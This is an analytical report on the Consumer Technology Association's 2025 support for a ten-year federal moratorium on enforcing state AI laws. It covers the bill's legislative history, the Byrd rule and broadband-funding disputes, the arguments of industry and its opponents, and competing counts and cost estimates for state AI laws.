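# The Consumer Technology Association's support for the 2025 ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

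## The association and the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws

In May and June 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a US trade association, urged Congress to bar states from enforcing artificial intelligence laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the proposal from a budget bill, as Fechner reported in *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the US consumer technology industry and owns CES, the annual technology show. In 2025, Gary Shapiro was its chief executive and Kinsey Fabrizio its president. Fabrizio told a House subcommittee that CTA had more than 1,200 member companies, 80 percent of them startups or small and mid-sized businesses (*Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, 2025). In a June 24 letter to Senate leaders, Shapiro wrote that more than 80 percent were small businesses, without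 mentioning mid-sized ones. Both figures are CTA's own, and by Fabrizio's, roughly 240 members are larger companies. CES had more than 4,500 exhibitors in 2025, including large firms such as John Deere, Siemens and Waymo, whose AI products Fabrizio described to the subcommittee. CTA also writes technical standards, including some on AI transparency.

The measure that CTA backed was a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the measure, classed it as express preemption because Congress would have stated outright which state laws could not operate. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank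 that opposed the measure, noted that preemption ordinarily replaces a state rule with a federal one, whereas a moratorium suspends state power for a time and requires no federal rule. She preferred floor preemption, in which Congress sets a national minimum and states may go further, as they may under the Clean Air Act. CTA argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a federal framework.

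### The House text

The provision came from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which took up its part of the budget bill on May 13. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, but Republicans defeated it, according to S&P Global. Early the next morning the committee approved the text by 29 votes to 24, as Bracy reported in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The Budget Committee voted against the whole bill on May 16, but it moved forward within days. Representative Luz Rivas made a last attempt to strike the moratorium, which the Rules Committee rejected, and on May 22 the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. IAPP, the association for privacy professionals, observed that the bill's tax and spending measures had attracted far more attention than the moratorium.

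Section 43201(c) of the bill, H.R. 1, would have barred any state or "political subdivision", such as a city or county, from enforcing a law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years after enactment. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives the full wording in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). Because the ban covered only enforcement, legislatures could still have passed AI laws, though Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought few would bother. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* also lists existing laws that could not have been enforced, including Colorado's requirement that developers and users of high-risk AI guard against algorithmic discrimination, and Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell consumers when they are dealing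 with generative AI.

The wording is less clear on whether private people could still have sued under a state AI law, since the ban named only states and their subdivisions. Cantwell assumed they could not, and gave as an example the right of people to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The exceptions lend her some support because they include "civil liability" in the list of requirements that states could not place on AI.

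Between the committee vote and the floor vote, the drafters limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce". An earlier version, which Bracy quoted from a committee memorandum of May 11, lacked that phrase. The phrase mattered most for laws about a state's own use of AI, and even critics of the moratorium disagreed about its effect. Cantwell listed New Hampshire's limits on AI in state agencies among the laws at risk, reasoning that agencies buy commercial systems. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considered the same law unlikely to be blocked because, in his view, it did not regulate interstate commerce.

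The bill covered three kinds of technology, and its definitions overlapped:

- An "artificial intelligence model" was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn defined inputs into outputs.
- An "artificial intelligence system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI.
- An "automated decision system" was any computational process, with roots in machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

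The drafters borrowed their definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The third category was the broadest because it included statistical modeling, which is far older than what most people now call AI. A formula that scores loan applicants could qualify even if it used no machine learning.

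A "rule of construction" set out which laws would be exempt from the ban. States could still enforce laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or ease its deployment, and laws that streamlined permits, zoning or procurement to help people adopt it. They could impose substantive requirements on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax only if federal law already imposed the same requirement, or if a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Fees and bonds had to be reasonable, cost-based and equal for comparable systems.

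Supporters read the passage on generally applicable laws as protecting technology-neutral laws, which apply to conduct whether or not AI is involved. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of a general ban on deceptive practices. But the drafters joined the exception's conditions with "and". Under a literal reading, a law had to meet all of them, and an ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first one because its primary purpose is not to help anyone deploy AI. The legal scholar Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support in the text for the claim that it spared generally applicable laws. Supporters could still argue that a statute that never singles out AI does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer thought that courts might read an ambiguous ban narrowly, under a canon that presumes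 against preemption, though they acknowledged a debate over whether the canon applies to express preemption. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how judges would have read the ban, not on the exception. How much protection consumers would have kept became one of the main disputes over the moratorium.

House Republicans added the only independent exception, for criminal law, before the floor vote. It let states enforce any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the change followed talks with consumer protection groups and would preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The exception did not cover laws with only civil penalties, such as Arizona's law on deceptive deepfakes of political candidates.

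### Why a budget bill carried it

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for spending and tax legislation, needs only a simple majority. Weil thought the moratorium almost certainly could not have passed as ordinary legislation, and suggested that its sponsors may have put it in the budget bill for that reason.

The Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can include. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must be more than "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects. A provision with no budgetary effect can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect. Any senator may object to a provision under the rule, and if the presiding officer agrees, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure,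 hears both parties before the bill reaches the floor, and the majority usually removes any provision she advises against.

House drafters put the moratorium in the same section as a $500 million grant to the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said the moratorium protected "the integrity of this project". According to Frazier and Thierer, supporters also argued that a uniform national market would speed growth and so raise tax revenue.

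Neither argument was strong. The department could replace its old software whether or not Colorado enforced a law on algorithmic discrimination, so it is hard to call the ban a necessary condition of the funding. On growth, Weil pointed to the parliamentarian's 2021 advice against a higher federal minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, had found that the increase would have substantial budgetary effects, including higher pay for some federal workers, but the parliamentarian still considered them incidental to a change in labor policy. The fiscal effects of suspending state AI laws were far more remote.

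### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own version of the moratorium. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The new text attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for high-speed internet that Congress created in 2021. It added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. The House version had also included $500 million, but that money would have gone to the Commerce Department's own computers.

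TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the wording, which barred the Commerce Department from legally committing BEAD money to any state that was out of compliance with the moratorium and required states to certify their compliance. If a state broke the terms, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, could take back ("deobligate") its grant. The committee kept most of the House's exceptions but dropped the one for criminal penalties.

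Alvarez disagreed with most accounts, which described the result as a funding condition, and the June 5 wording supports her. The clause containing the ban applied to every "eligible entity", which in BEAD's terms means every state and territory, whether or not it accepted new money. The funding penalty was separate, and the ban could apply without it.

Over the weekend of June 21–22, the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared a revised version. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the ruling a surprise and attributed it to the measure's link to federal spending. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that Cruz's drafters had by then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". It still lasted ten years. CTA's letter of June 24 used the old name and did not mention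 broadband.

The committee published the revised text on June 25. The ban now applied only to states and localities for which the government obligated BEAD money after enactment. Cruz presented this as optional, since only states that wanted part of the new $500 million would have to pause their AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". According to the summary, $25 million of the fund would pay NTIA to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure, and participating states would have to use those contracts or match their cost.

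Cruz and Cantwell disagreed over whether only the $500 million was at stake or the entire $42.45 billion. Cruz's office told reporters that the government had already obligated all the older money and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition reached only the new fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). In reply, Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* noted that the condition covered money under "this section", which was the whole BEAD statute. NTIA had obligated the older money to the states, but the states had not yet passed any on to the companies that would build the networks, and the new text restricted that step too. Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and AI laws in force. By her account, Utah would have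 had to certify compliance even if it never requested any of the new fund. If NTIA then took the $317 million back, Utah could recover it only by accepting the pause.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), reached much the same conclusion. It added that states needed NTIA's approval of their final plans before they could draw most of their money, so the agency could withhold approval until a state complied. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NTIA, had posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". An optional program could hardly have created a single standard if some states declined to take part. Cantwell had the stronger argument about what the June 25 wording allowed, though none of this proves that the administration planned to use the larger fund as leverage.

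Parliamentarian MacDonough met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of June 25 and voiced concern that the provision might break the reconciliation rules after all, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. The next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) linked the new review to confusion over how much grant money the provision would cover.

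Cruz's side produced new wording by Friday, June 27, and the Center for American Progress found that it fixed nearly every problem the group had identified. MacDonough approved the provision that day. "The issue is settled," Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's release *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which listed CTA among the measure's backers. MacDonough's approval settled the procedural question, but a state that accepted any of the new fund and then enforced its AI laws could still lose its existing BEAD broadband grant as well as the new money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explained.

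## What the association and its allies argued

CTA made its case for the moratorium in two letters, one to each chamber of Congress. On May 20, 2025, two days before the House vote, three leaders of its Entrepreneur Council (Skip West, Jennifer Bernards and Ximena Gates) told Speaker Mike Johnson that CTA "enthusiastically supports" the measure (CTA, 2025). On June 24, a week before the Senate vote, Shapiro wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, asking them to keep the moratorium in the final bill (CTA, 2025). He repeated most of the entrepreneurs' points, but he dropped several of their examples and explained differently how consumers would stay protected.

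### Why CTA said state laws would favor large companies

The main argument was based on the number of state and local AI bills. The entrepreneurs wrote that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending in state legislatures. Shapiro wrote that legislators had introduced over 1,000 state and local bills in 2025, many of them "overlapping, inconsistent, or outright contradictory". A company that sells one product nationally has to read each law that passes, decide whether it covers the product, and perhaps change the product or its paperwork for that state.

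Both figures count bills, not laws, but the argument holds even if most of the bills fail, because a handful of laws with different definitions and duties would be enough to multiply the work of complying. CTA had given a fuller account earlier in the year, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Comments of the Consumer Technology Association* put the count at 781 bills in 47 state legislatures after the first 66 days of 2025. It also cited AI laws that Utah, Colorado and California had already passed, and state privacy laws that put duties on companies using automated decisions.

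CTA also argued that compliance costs would hurt competition. Much of the legal work costs about the same whether a company has ten employees or a hundred thousand, so it takes a far larger share of a small company's budget. The entrepreneurs wrote that only companies with "armies of compliance lawyers" could cope with 50 sets of rules, not startups or open-source communities. Shapiro added that some products would never reach the market because compliance would cost more than development. If that is right, critics were wrong to call the moratorium a gift to "Big Tech", because state AI laws protect the largest companies from new competitors.

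This is CTA's best argument, and it is right about relative costs, since a pause would have saved startups more in proportion to their size. But large companies, which CTA also represents, would have saved money too, probably more in dollars, so the argument does not show that the moratorium would have hurt them.

Neither letter estimated what the patchwork would cost. *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* (Shapiro, 2023), from a Senate forum on AI in November 2023, cited a think tank's estimate that going without a federal privacy law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including more than $200 billion for small businesses. Those figures concern privacy rules and cannot be used to estimate the cost of AI laws.

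Some of CTA's other filings complicate the small-business argument. In an April 2, 2025, letter to the leaders of the House Judiciary Committee and its antitrust subcommittee, CTA (2025) said that entrepreneurs need talent, computing power, high-quality data and investment in research to compete in AI. The moratorium would not have supplied any of these. In its advice to the White House, CTA proposed that any new obligations take account of a company's size, revenue, age and number of users. A state AI law written that way would spare small companies much of the burden without preemption. CTA could fairly answer that a startup would still need a lawyer to determine whether it qualified for lighter obligations in each state.

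### Who would protect consumers during the pause

CTA also had to explain who would deal with harmful uses of AI during the ten-year moratorium. In May, the entrepreneurs pointed mostly to the federal government. They wrote that the pause did not mean "abdicating oversight" because Congress would build its framework on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, and on the expertise of the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department.

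By June, Shapiro was answering critics who said the moratorium would stop states from protecting their residents, and he described a larger role for states than he had before. CTA now said states could still act "in technology-neutral ways" against deception, discrimination or safety risks, provided they did not single out AI or impose conflicting technical requirements on its design or use.

The idea is that illegal discrimination does a loan applicant the same harm whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. If the law already forbids that harm, a separate AI law adds cost and little protection. It may also go out of date sooner, because it regulates a technology that keeps changing.

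CTA already held this view in July 2024, when it submitted a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell then chaired, with Cruz as the senior Republican. CTA (2024) urged the senators to rely on existing bans on discrimination and deception, "regardless of whether the harm stems from human or machine actions". It wanted any new AI rules to build on those laws and to address uses and outcomes rather than models and algorithms.

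This is a serious position on how laws should be written, but it was less reliable as a description of the moratorium, because the exception for generally applicable laws had conditions that an ordinary consumer statute might not meet. Shapiro wrote as though such statutes were certain to be protected and did not discuss the exception's wording.

### The 1990s internet, Europe and China

CTA argued that Congress had kept states from regulating the internet piecemeal in the 1990s, that the commercial internet had then flourished and American companies had come to lead it, and that Congress should do the same for AI. In May CTA cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a broad overhaul of communications law, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access. In June Shapiro named only the tax law. It is the closer match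 in form because it too began as a temporary moratorium on state action, but it restricted only taxes.

In 2023, Shapiro had cited laws from the 1990s to make a different argument, about liability. At the Senate forum, he asked Congress to shield AI developers from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits". He praised the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act because they protected online platforms from copyright and defamation suits, as long as the platforms met certain conditions.

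The entrepreneurs wrote that Europe's "heavy-handed, prescriptive" AI rules had already stifled innovation there, and that if the United States regulated AI "into paralysis," it would cede the future to China. Shapiro's letter left out Europe and concentrated on China, which he described as moving fast with unified national investment and a centralized strategy.

In 2023 he had presented China as a case of too much regulation. He told the forum that China's rules placed heavy obligations on AI companies and users to protect the government's interests, while the European Union burdened companies in the name of personal control over data. He called both "undesirable extremes". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system that competed with some of the best American models, later made China look more formidable, and CTA's April 2025 letter cited it as proof that the United States had no monopoly on AI innovation.

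The comparison with China supports a national AI policy more directly than it supports the moratorium. If China's advantage is that it has one plan, the United States would need a plan of its own, and suspending state laws would only clear the way for one.

### Time for Congress to act

Finally, CTA argued that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. CTA had wanted such rules since at least September 2023, when it announced an AI program that included a National AI Policy Framework (CTA 2023). It published the framework that October. Shapiro told the Senate forum that CTA had worked on it with member companies and had taken elements from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

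CTA's framework called for flexible regulation, as summarized in its two-page *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*. Companies that develop or deploy AI systems would have had to adopt procedures to identify, measure and manage the risks, with further obligations for "high-risk" systems. According to Shapiro, companies that certified their own compliance with an accepted standard, or had an outside body certify it, would have received safe harbor, a form of legal protection. Once Congress enacted the policy, it would have expressly preempted "all state and local regulations regarding AI".

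CTA had favored broad preemption long before the moratorium. At least for privacy, it had also rejected floor preemption, which lets states add their own requirements to federal law. Shapiro argued in 2023 that a federal privacy law of this kind would "confuse consumers and developers".

In May 2025, CTA endorsed a measure that would suspend state AI laws first and leave national rules for later. It had previously tied preemption to national rules. Under the 2023 framework, states would have lost their power over AI when Congress enacted those rules. In July 2024, CTA praised a Senate bill that placed heavier requirements on high-risk uses of AI and urged the Commerce Committee to include preemption in any final package. On April 2, 2025, seven weeks before it endorsed the moratorium, it asked the House subcommittee for a "risk-based, sector-specific federal framework" that would preempt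 conflicting state and local mandates.

There is a reasonable case for that order, since Congress is slow and state laws are hard to displace once agencies enforce them and companies have built products around them. CTA had warned in 2024 that states were just starting to pass comprehensive AI laws and that Congress urgently needed to act. But neither of the 2025 letters explained why the pause should last ten years, or what should happen if Congress did not act in that time. The entrepreneurs at least offered CTA's framework as "one such pathway" for Congress, while Shapiro asked for a "rational, unified national framework" without saying what should be in it.

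By then, CTA had also become less supportive of federal rules. In its early-2025 advice to the White House, it wanted new regulation only when "absolutely necessary", and only after a rigorous cost-benefit analysis. It still supported narrow requirements for the most advanced models if they reached capabilities that mattered for national security. In the same filing, CTA asked for a federal statute to preempt "conflicting or inconsistent" state laws, a smaller class than the moratorium would have covered.

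In an earlier statement on the need for national AI rules, CTA cited surveys showing that Americans wanted AI regulation and wanted the federal government to lead it. Neither letter makes this argument. The surveys give Congress a good reason to legislate, but they are a weaker reason to pass a measure that would have halted state regulation before any federal rules existed.

### What the allies added

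Other business groups made much the same case, and some extended it. The largest coalition signed a June 9 letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) to Thune and Schumer. The national signatories included associations of meat companies, oil producers and wholesalers. More than 100 state and local business groups also signed, most of them chambers of commerce. Few of these organizations represent companies that develop AI, so their support suggested that businesses that only use AI, or expect to, also worried about state laws.

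The coalition's most original argument was that strict state laws would limit the products available in states that chose not to regulate, because companies prefer to offer one product nationwide and will design it to satisfy the strictest laws. This is a real concern about one state's power over another's residents, but it is in tension with the complaint about 50 different regimes. If a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest one, it has a single standard to meet. It faces 50 different regimes only where the laws conflict or each state requires its own filings.

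The Chamber also cited statistics, which CTA's letters mostly lacked. It used a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and a Salesforce study in which 91 percent of small and medium-sized businesses using AI said it would boost their revenue. Neither figure measures the effect of state laws. The Chamber's own September 2024 report was more relevant. In it, 25 percent of small business owners said they were not using AI tools because of concern about "legal or compliance issues", and most small businesses worried that other states' laws would raise their compliance and litigation costs. These answers show that legal uncertainty was discouraging some owners, but not that AI-specific state laws were the cause, since "legal or compliance issues" could equally mean copyright, privacy or a federal rule.

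The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents investors in startups, wrote to Thune on June 26. NVCA (2025) extended the small-company argument to investors, saying that conflicting laws create uncertainty for them as well as for founders and could drive capital and talent out of the country. It added that the cost could be fatal for an early-stage company. NVCA described the moratorium as covering "all" state and local AI regulation and did not repeat Shapiro's assurance about technology-neutral laws. It also wanted the ten-year pause "paired with thoughtful, adaptive federal standards", which is closer to what CTA had asked for in April than to what the bill contained.

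Three technology industry groups also supported the moratorium. On May 13, the day the House committee took up the provision, Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed it as a step toward consistency that would keep American developers competitive abroad. He objected to "inconsistent" regulation (CCIA, 2025). NetChoice told senators that 50 regulatory frameworks would be an "impossible compliance burden" and called the measure a "temporary pause", the name Cruz's drafters had given it. The Technology Councils of North America supported it on similar grounds and also emphasized startups and small businesses.

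Americans for Tax Reform, the anti-tax group that Grover Norquist leads, argued that Congress should preempt state AI rules, as it had preempted internet taxes, because AI is "plainly interstate commerce" and the Constitution gives Congress authority over interstate commerce. The group also thought that companies could not comply with 50 state laws "even if they are not totally egregious".

Americans for Tax Reform also openly discussed the moratorium's link to broadband money, which Shapiro's letter did not mention. Under the BEAD condition, a state might have to choose between its AI laws and federal broadband funds. Americans for Tax Reform presented the condition as a way past the Byrd rule and praised Cruz's committee for "threading the budgetary needle". Shapiro wrote after the parliamentarian had cleared the condition, but he presented the choice as one about AI policy alone.

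### Separate letters and the lobbying record

CTA and these groups wanted the same result, but their published letters suggest they campaigned more in parallel than together. CTA did not sign the Chamber's letter. Its *Resources* page lists two filings on the moratorium in May 2025, the letter to Johnson and a statement for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, both in CTA's name alone. The only coalition letter among that month's filings concerned an investigation into computer chips. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee named CTA alongside other supporters, but the committee compiled that list itself. CTA also wrote to Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, in May about the Colorado AI Act.

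Organizations that employ registered federal lobbyists must file a report every quarter. The report for April through June 2025, the period of both letters, was due on July 21 (Baran and Graham, 2025, *Lobbying Disclosure Act ("LDA") Reports Due This Month*). The form calls for a list of issues, the lobbyists and the offices they contacted, but only one spending total for the quarter. Because that total is not divided by issue, readers cannot tell what an organization spent on a single provision.

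CTA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January through March, signed on April 21, listed "issues related to artificial intelligence" and one AI research bill, but not the moratorium. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July through September, signed on October 20, listed the budget bill with the note "support of proposed AI moratorium". The note appears under both consumer issues and the computer industry, and the two entries name five lobbyists in total.

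The October entry is puzzling, because the Senate removed the moratorium on the first day of the quarter it covers. CTA may have lobbied up to the vote, or it may have carried the wording over from its previous report. CTA's lists do not always match the quarter they cover. The April report, for the quarter that ended on March 31, includes a resolution about a national emergency that the president declared on April 2.

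The October report, which covers 15 issue areas from tariffs to AM radio in cars, also shows CTA's interest in other parts of the bill. CTA supported the provisions on radio spectrum and listed another section among its telehealth issues.

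## What opponents answered, and the evidence on each dispute

Many of the moratorium's opponents were Republican state officials. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate against it. Venzke (2025), who urged senators on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union to strike the provision, listed their states, including Tennessee and Utah, which both had AI laws at risk. The governors wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy" and complained that Congress was burying the measure in a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general wrote that it was "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms. About 260 state legislators pointed to laws that protect patients and artists. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats excerpted all three letters in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. They also quoted the Heritage Foundation,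 a conservative think tank, which objected to overriding the states "with no federal safeguards to replace them".

More than 140 civil-society groups had made the same objection to the House on May 19, in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories, headed by Demand Progress, ranged from consumer and civil rights organizations to musicians' unions and an association of school superintendents. The Center for American Progress article *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025) reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures also opposed the measure, and that the House committee had approved it without holding a hearing on it. When the idea returned to Congress that November, 36 attorneys general signed a new letter against it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys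 General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

These groups all complained that the bill took away state protections and put no federal rules in their place. CTA answered that Congress would write the rules during the pause, but Congress's record gave opponents reason to doubt that. According to the Center for American Progress, the 2023–2024 Congress passed no AI bills. The next Congress had so far passed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

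The lack of federal rules also raised a constitutional problem. In the Carnegie Endowment article *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field. Congress must also regulate the private parties involved. Supporters could have replied that the moratorium gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, which is roughly how the Court has explained the preemption of state airline regulation. But federal regulators still oversee airlines, and the House bill created no federal scheme for AI.

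### How many laws there were, and whether they conflicted

CTA told Congress that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them contradictory. Opponents replied that bills are the wrong thing to count. The Center for American Progress argued that legislatures take up thousands of bills every session and drop most of them. At the time, IAPP's tracker listed only five enacted laws that governed private companies' AI across industries.

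The industry's own figures support the objection. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws in 2025, so about one bill in nine passed. The data ran only to July 10, so they exclude the laws California enacted that autumn. CCIA described all 131 laws as regulatory, but other counts suggest that most AI laws impose no requirements on private companies. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) that 110 of 136 laws contained no private-sector mandate. Its later *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 laws, 67 of which restricted deepfakes.

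In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) counted 276 laws over three years. Of these, 43 were budget measures that funded things like AI degree programs and wildfire forecasting. Only 12 states had passed laws that specifically regulated companies building or using AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) used a different test, whether a law had direct or indirect implications for such companies, and arrived at a similar number. The year-by-year totals below come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy center at New York University.

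| Count | Period | AI-related laws | Laws that regulate or affect private AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 2025, to July 10 | 131 | no separate figure |
| MultiState | 2025 | 144 | 28 |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | 276 | 33 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | no total | 27 |
| Brennen | 2025 | 159 | no separate figure |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | 109 | no separate figure |

When CTA was citing a thousand bills, companies had to obey dozens of state AI laws. CTA's best reply is that the number of laws was growing quickly. If MultiState and Hayden used similar definitions, most of the binding laws date from 2025.

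The counts also do not show whether any laws conflict in the strict sense, meaning that a company cannot obey one without breaking another. CCIA warned that each new law could conflict with another state's, but gave no example. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged the threat of conflicting laws on AI development "plausible, but unrealized". Colorado was the only state with a broad law that put heavy duties on developers. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had scaled back its own before passing it.

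Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. But by July 1 states had enacted fewer AI laws than the 121 Brennen counted by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. He thought federal pressure might explain part of the drop. Colorado, the standard example of an overreaching state, never enforced its AI Act. After a federal lawsuit and a court order that paused enforcement, it replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one based on notice and disclosure.

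The patchwork is easiest to see in the rules for chatbots. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of 2026. Brennen found that most of them build on earlier laws in California and New York requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm. But the details differ considerably. According to Engine, Oregon lets individuals sue, Georgia covers chatbots embedded in other products, and Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum, which is not an industry lobby, described the result as an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape" in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

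A company could still obey all of these laws by building for the strictest state, but complying with Tennessee's law might mean giving up a product that is legal elsewhere. CTA was right that state laws would overlap and differ, and it had better examples of this by 2026 than it had in 2025. There is much less evidence for its claim that the laws contradicted one another.

### What the laws cost small companies

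CTA said that a patchwork of state AI laws would burden small companies most. Most of the figures for this came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which found in September 2024 that legal worries kept 25 percent of small-business owners from using AI. At that time, states had passed few of the AI laws that bind companies, and Colorado's was more than a year from taking effect, so few of those owners can have been reporting costs from state AI laws.

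In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who worked on the Chamber's technology policy, reported that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers do concern state AI laws, but they are predictions made to an organization that was campaigning for preemption.

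Crenshaw and Richards also put the cost to a small business in California at nearly $16,000 a year. That figure includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as rules on automated decisions, so the AI share is smaller. They imagined a local coffee shop hesitating to use AI to expand across state lines. But California's privacy law, the source of these rules, covers few coffee shops. It applies only to companies that have more than about $26 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

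Their largest numbers came from an economic model. The Common Sense Institute, a research group, had projected that Colorado's law would reduce employment in the state by 40,000 jobs and productivity by 1 percent. The Chamber applied the 1 percent decline to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs by 2030. The 1 percent is itself a projection about a law that had not taken effect (and never did). A more basic problem is that the model applies Colorado's rules to every state. It therefore estimates the cost of one strict national standard, which would be the same under a federal law with the same requirements. It doesn't measure the cost of having state laws that differ.

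Colorado's Act also let organizations with fewer than 50 full-time employees skip the risk-management program and the impact assessments if they used a system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data and shared the developer's assessment. A small employer that bought hiring software off the shelf would have avoided much of the paperwork, but a ten-person startup that built such software would still have had a developer's duties.

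CCIA's $600 billion estimate, the best-known figure in the debate, measures savings to the federal government, not to small firms. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue through 2035. CCIA took a forecast from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton model that AI would raise economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035, calculated the tax on that growth, and credited all of it to preemption. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years without preemption, although CCIA's own article says workers who use AI are already 15 percent more productive on average. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the growth, the revenue would be about $56 billion.

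The other $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracting, assuming that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent. CCIA gave no evidence for that figure. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist six months earlier, used different forecasts and estimated a total of up to $269 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also noted that the $600 billion estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

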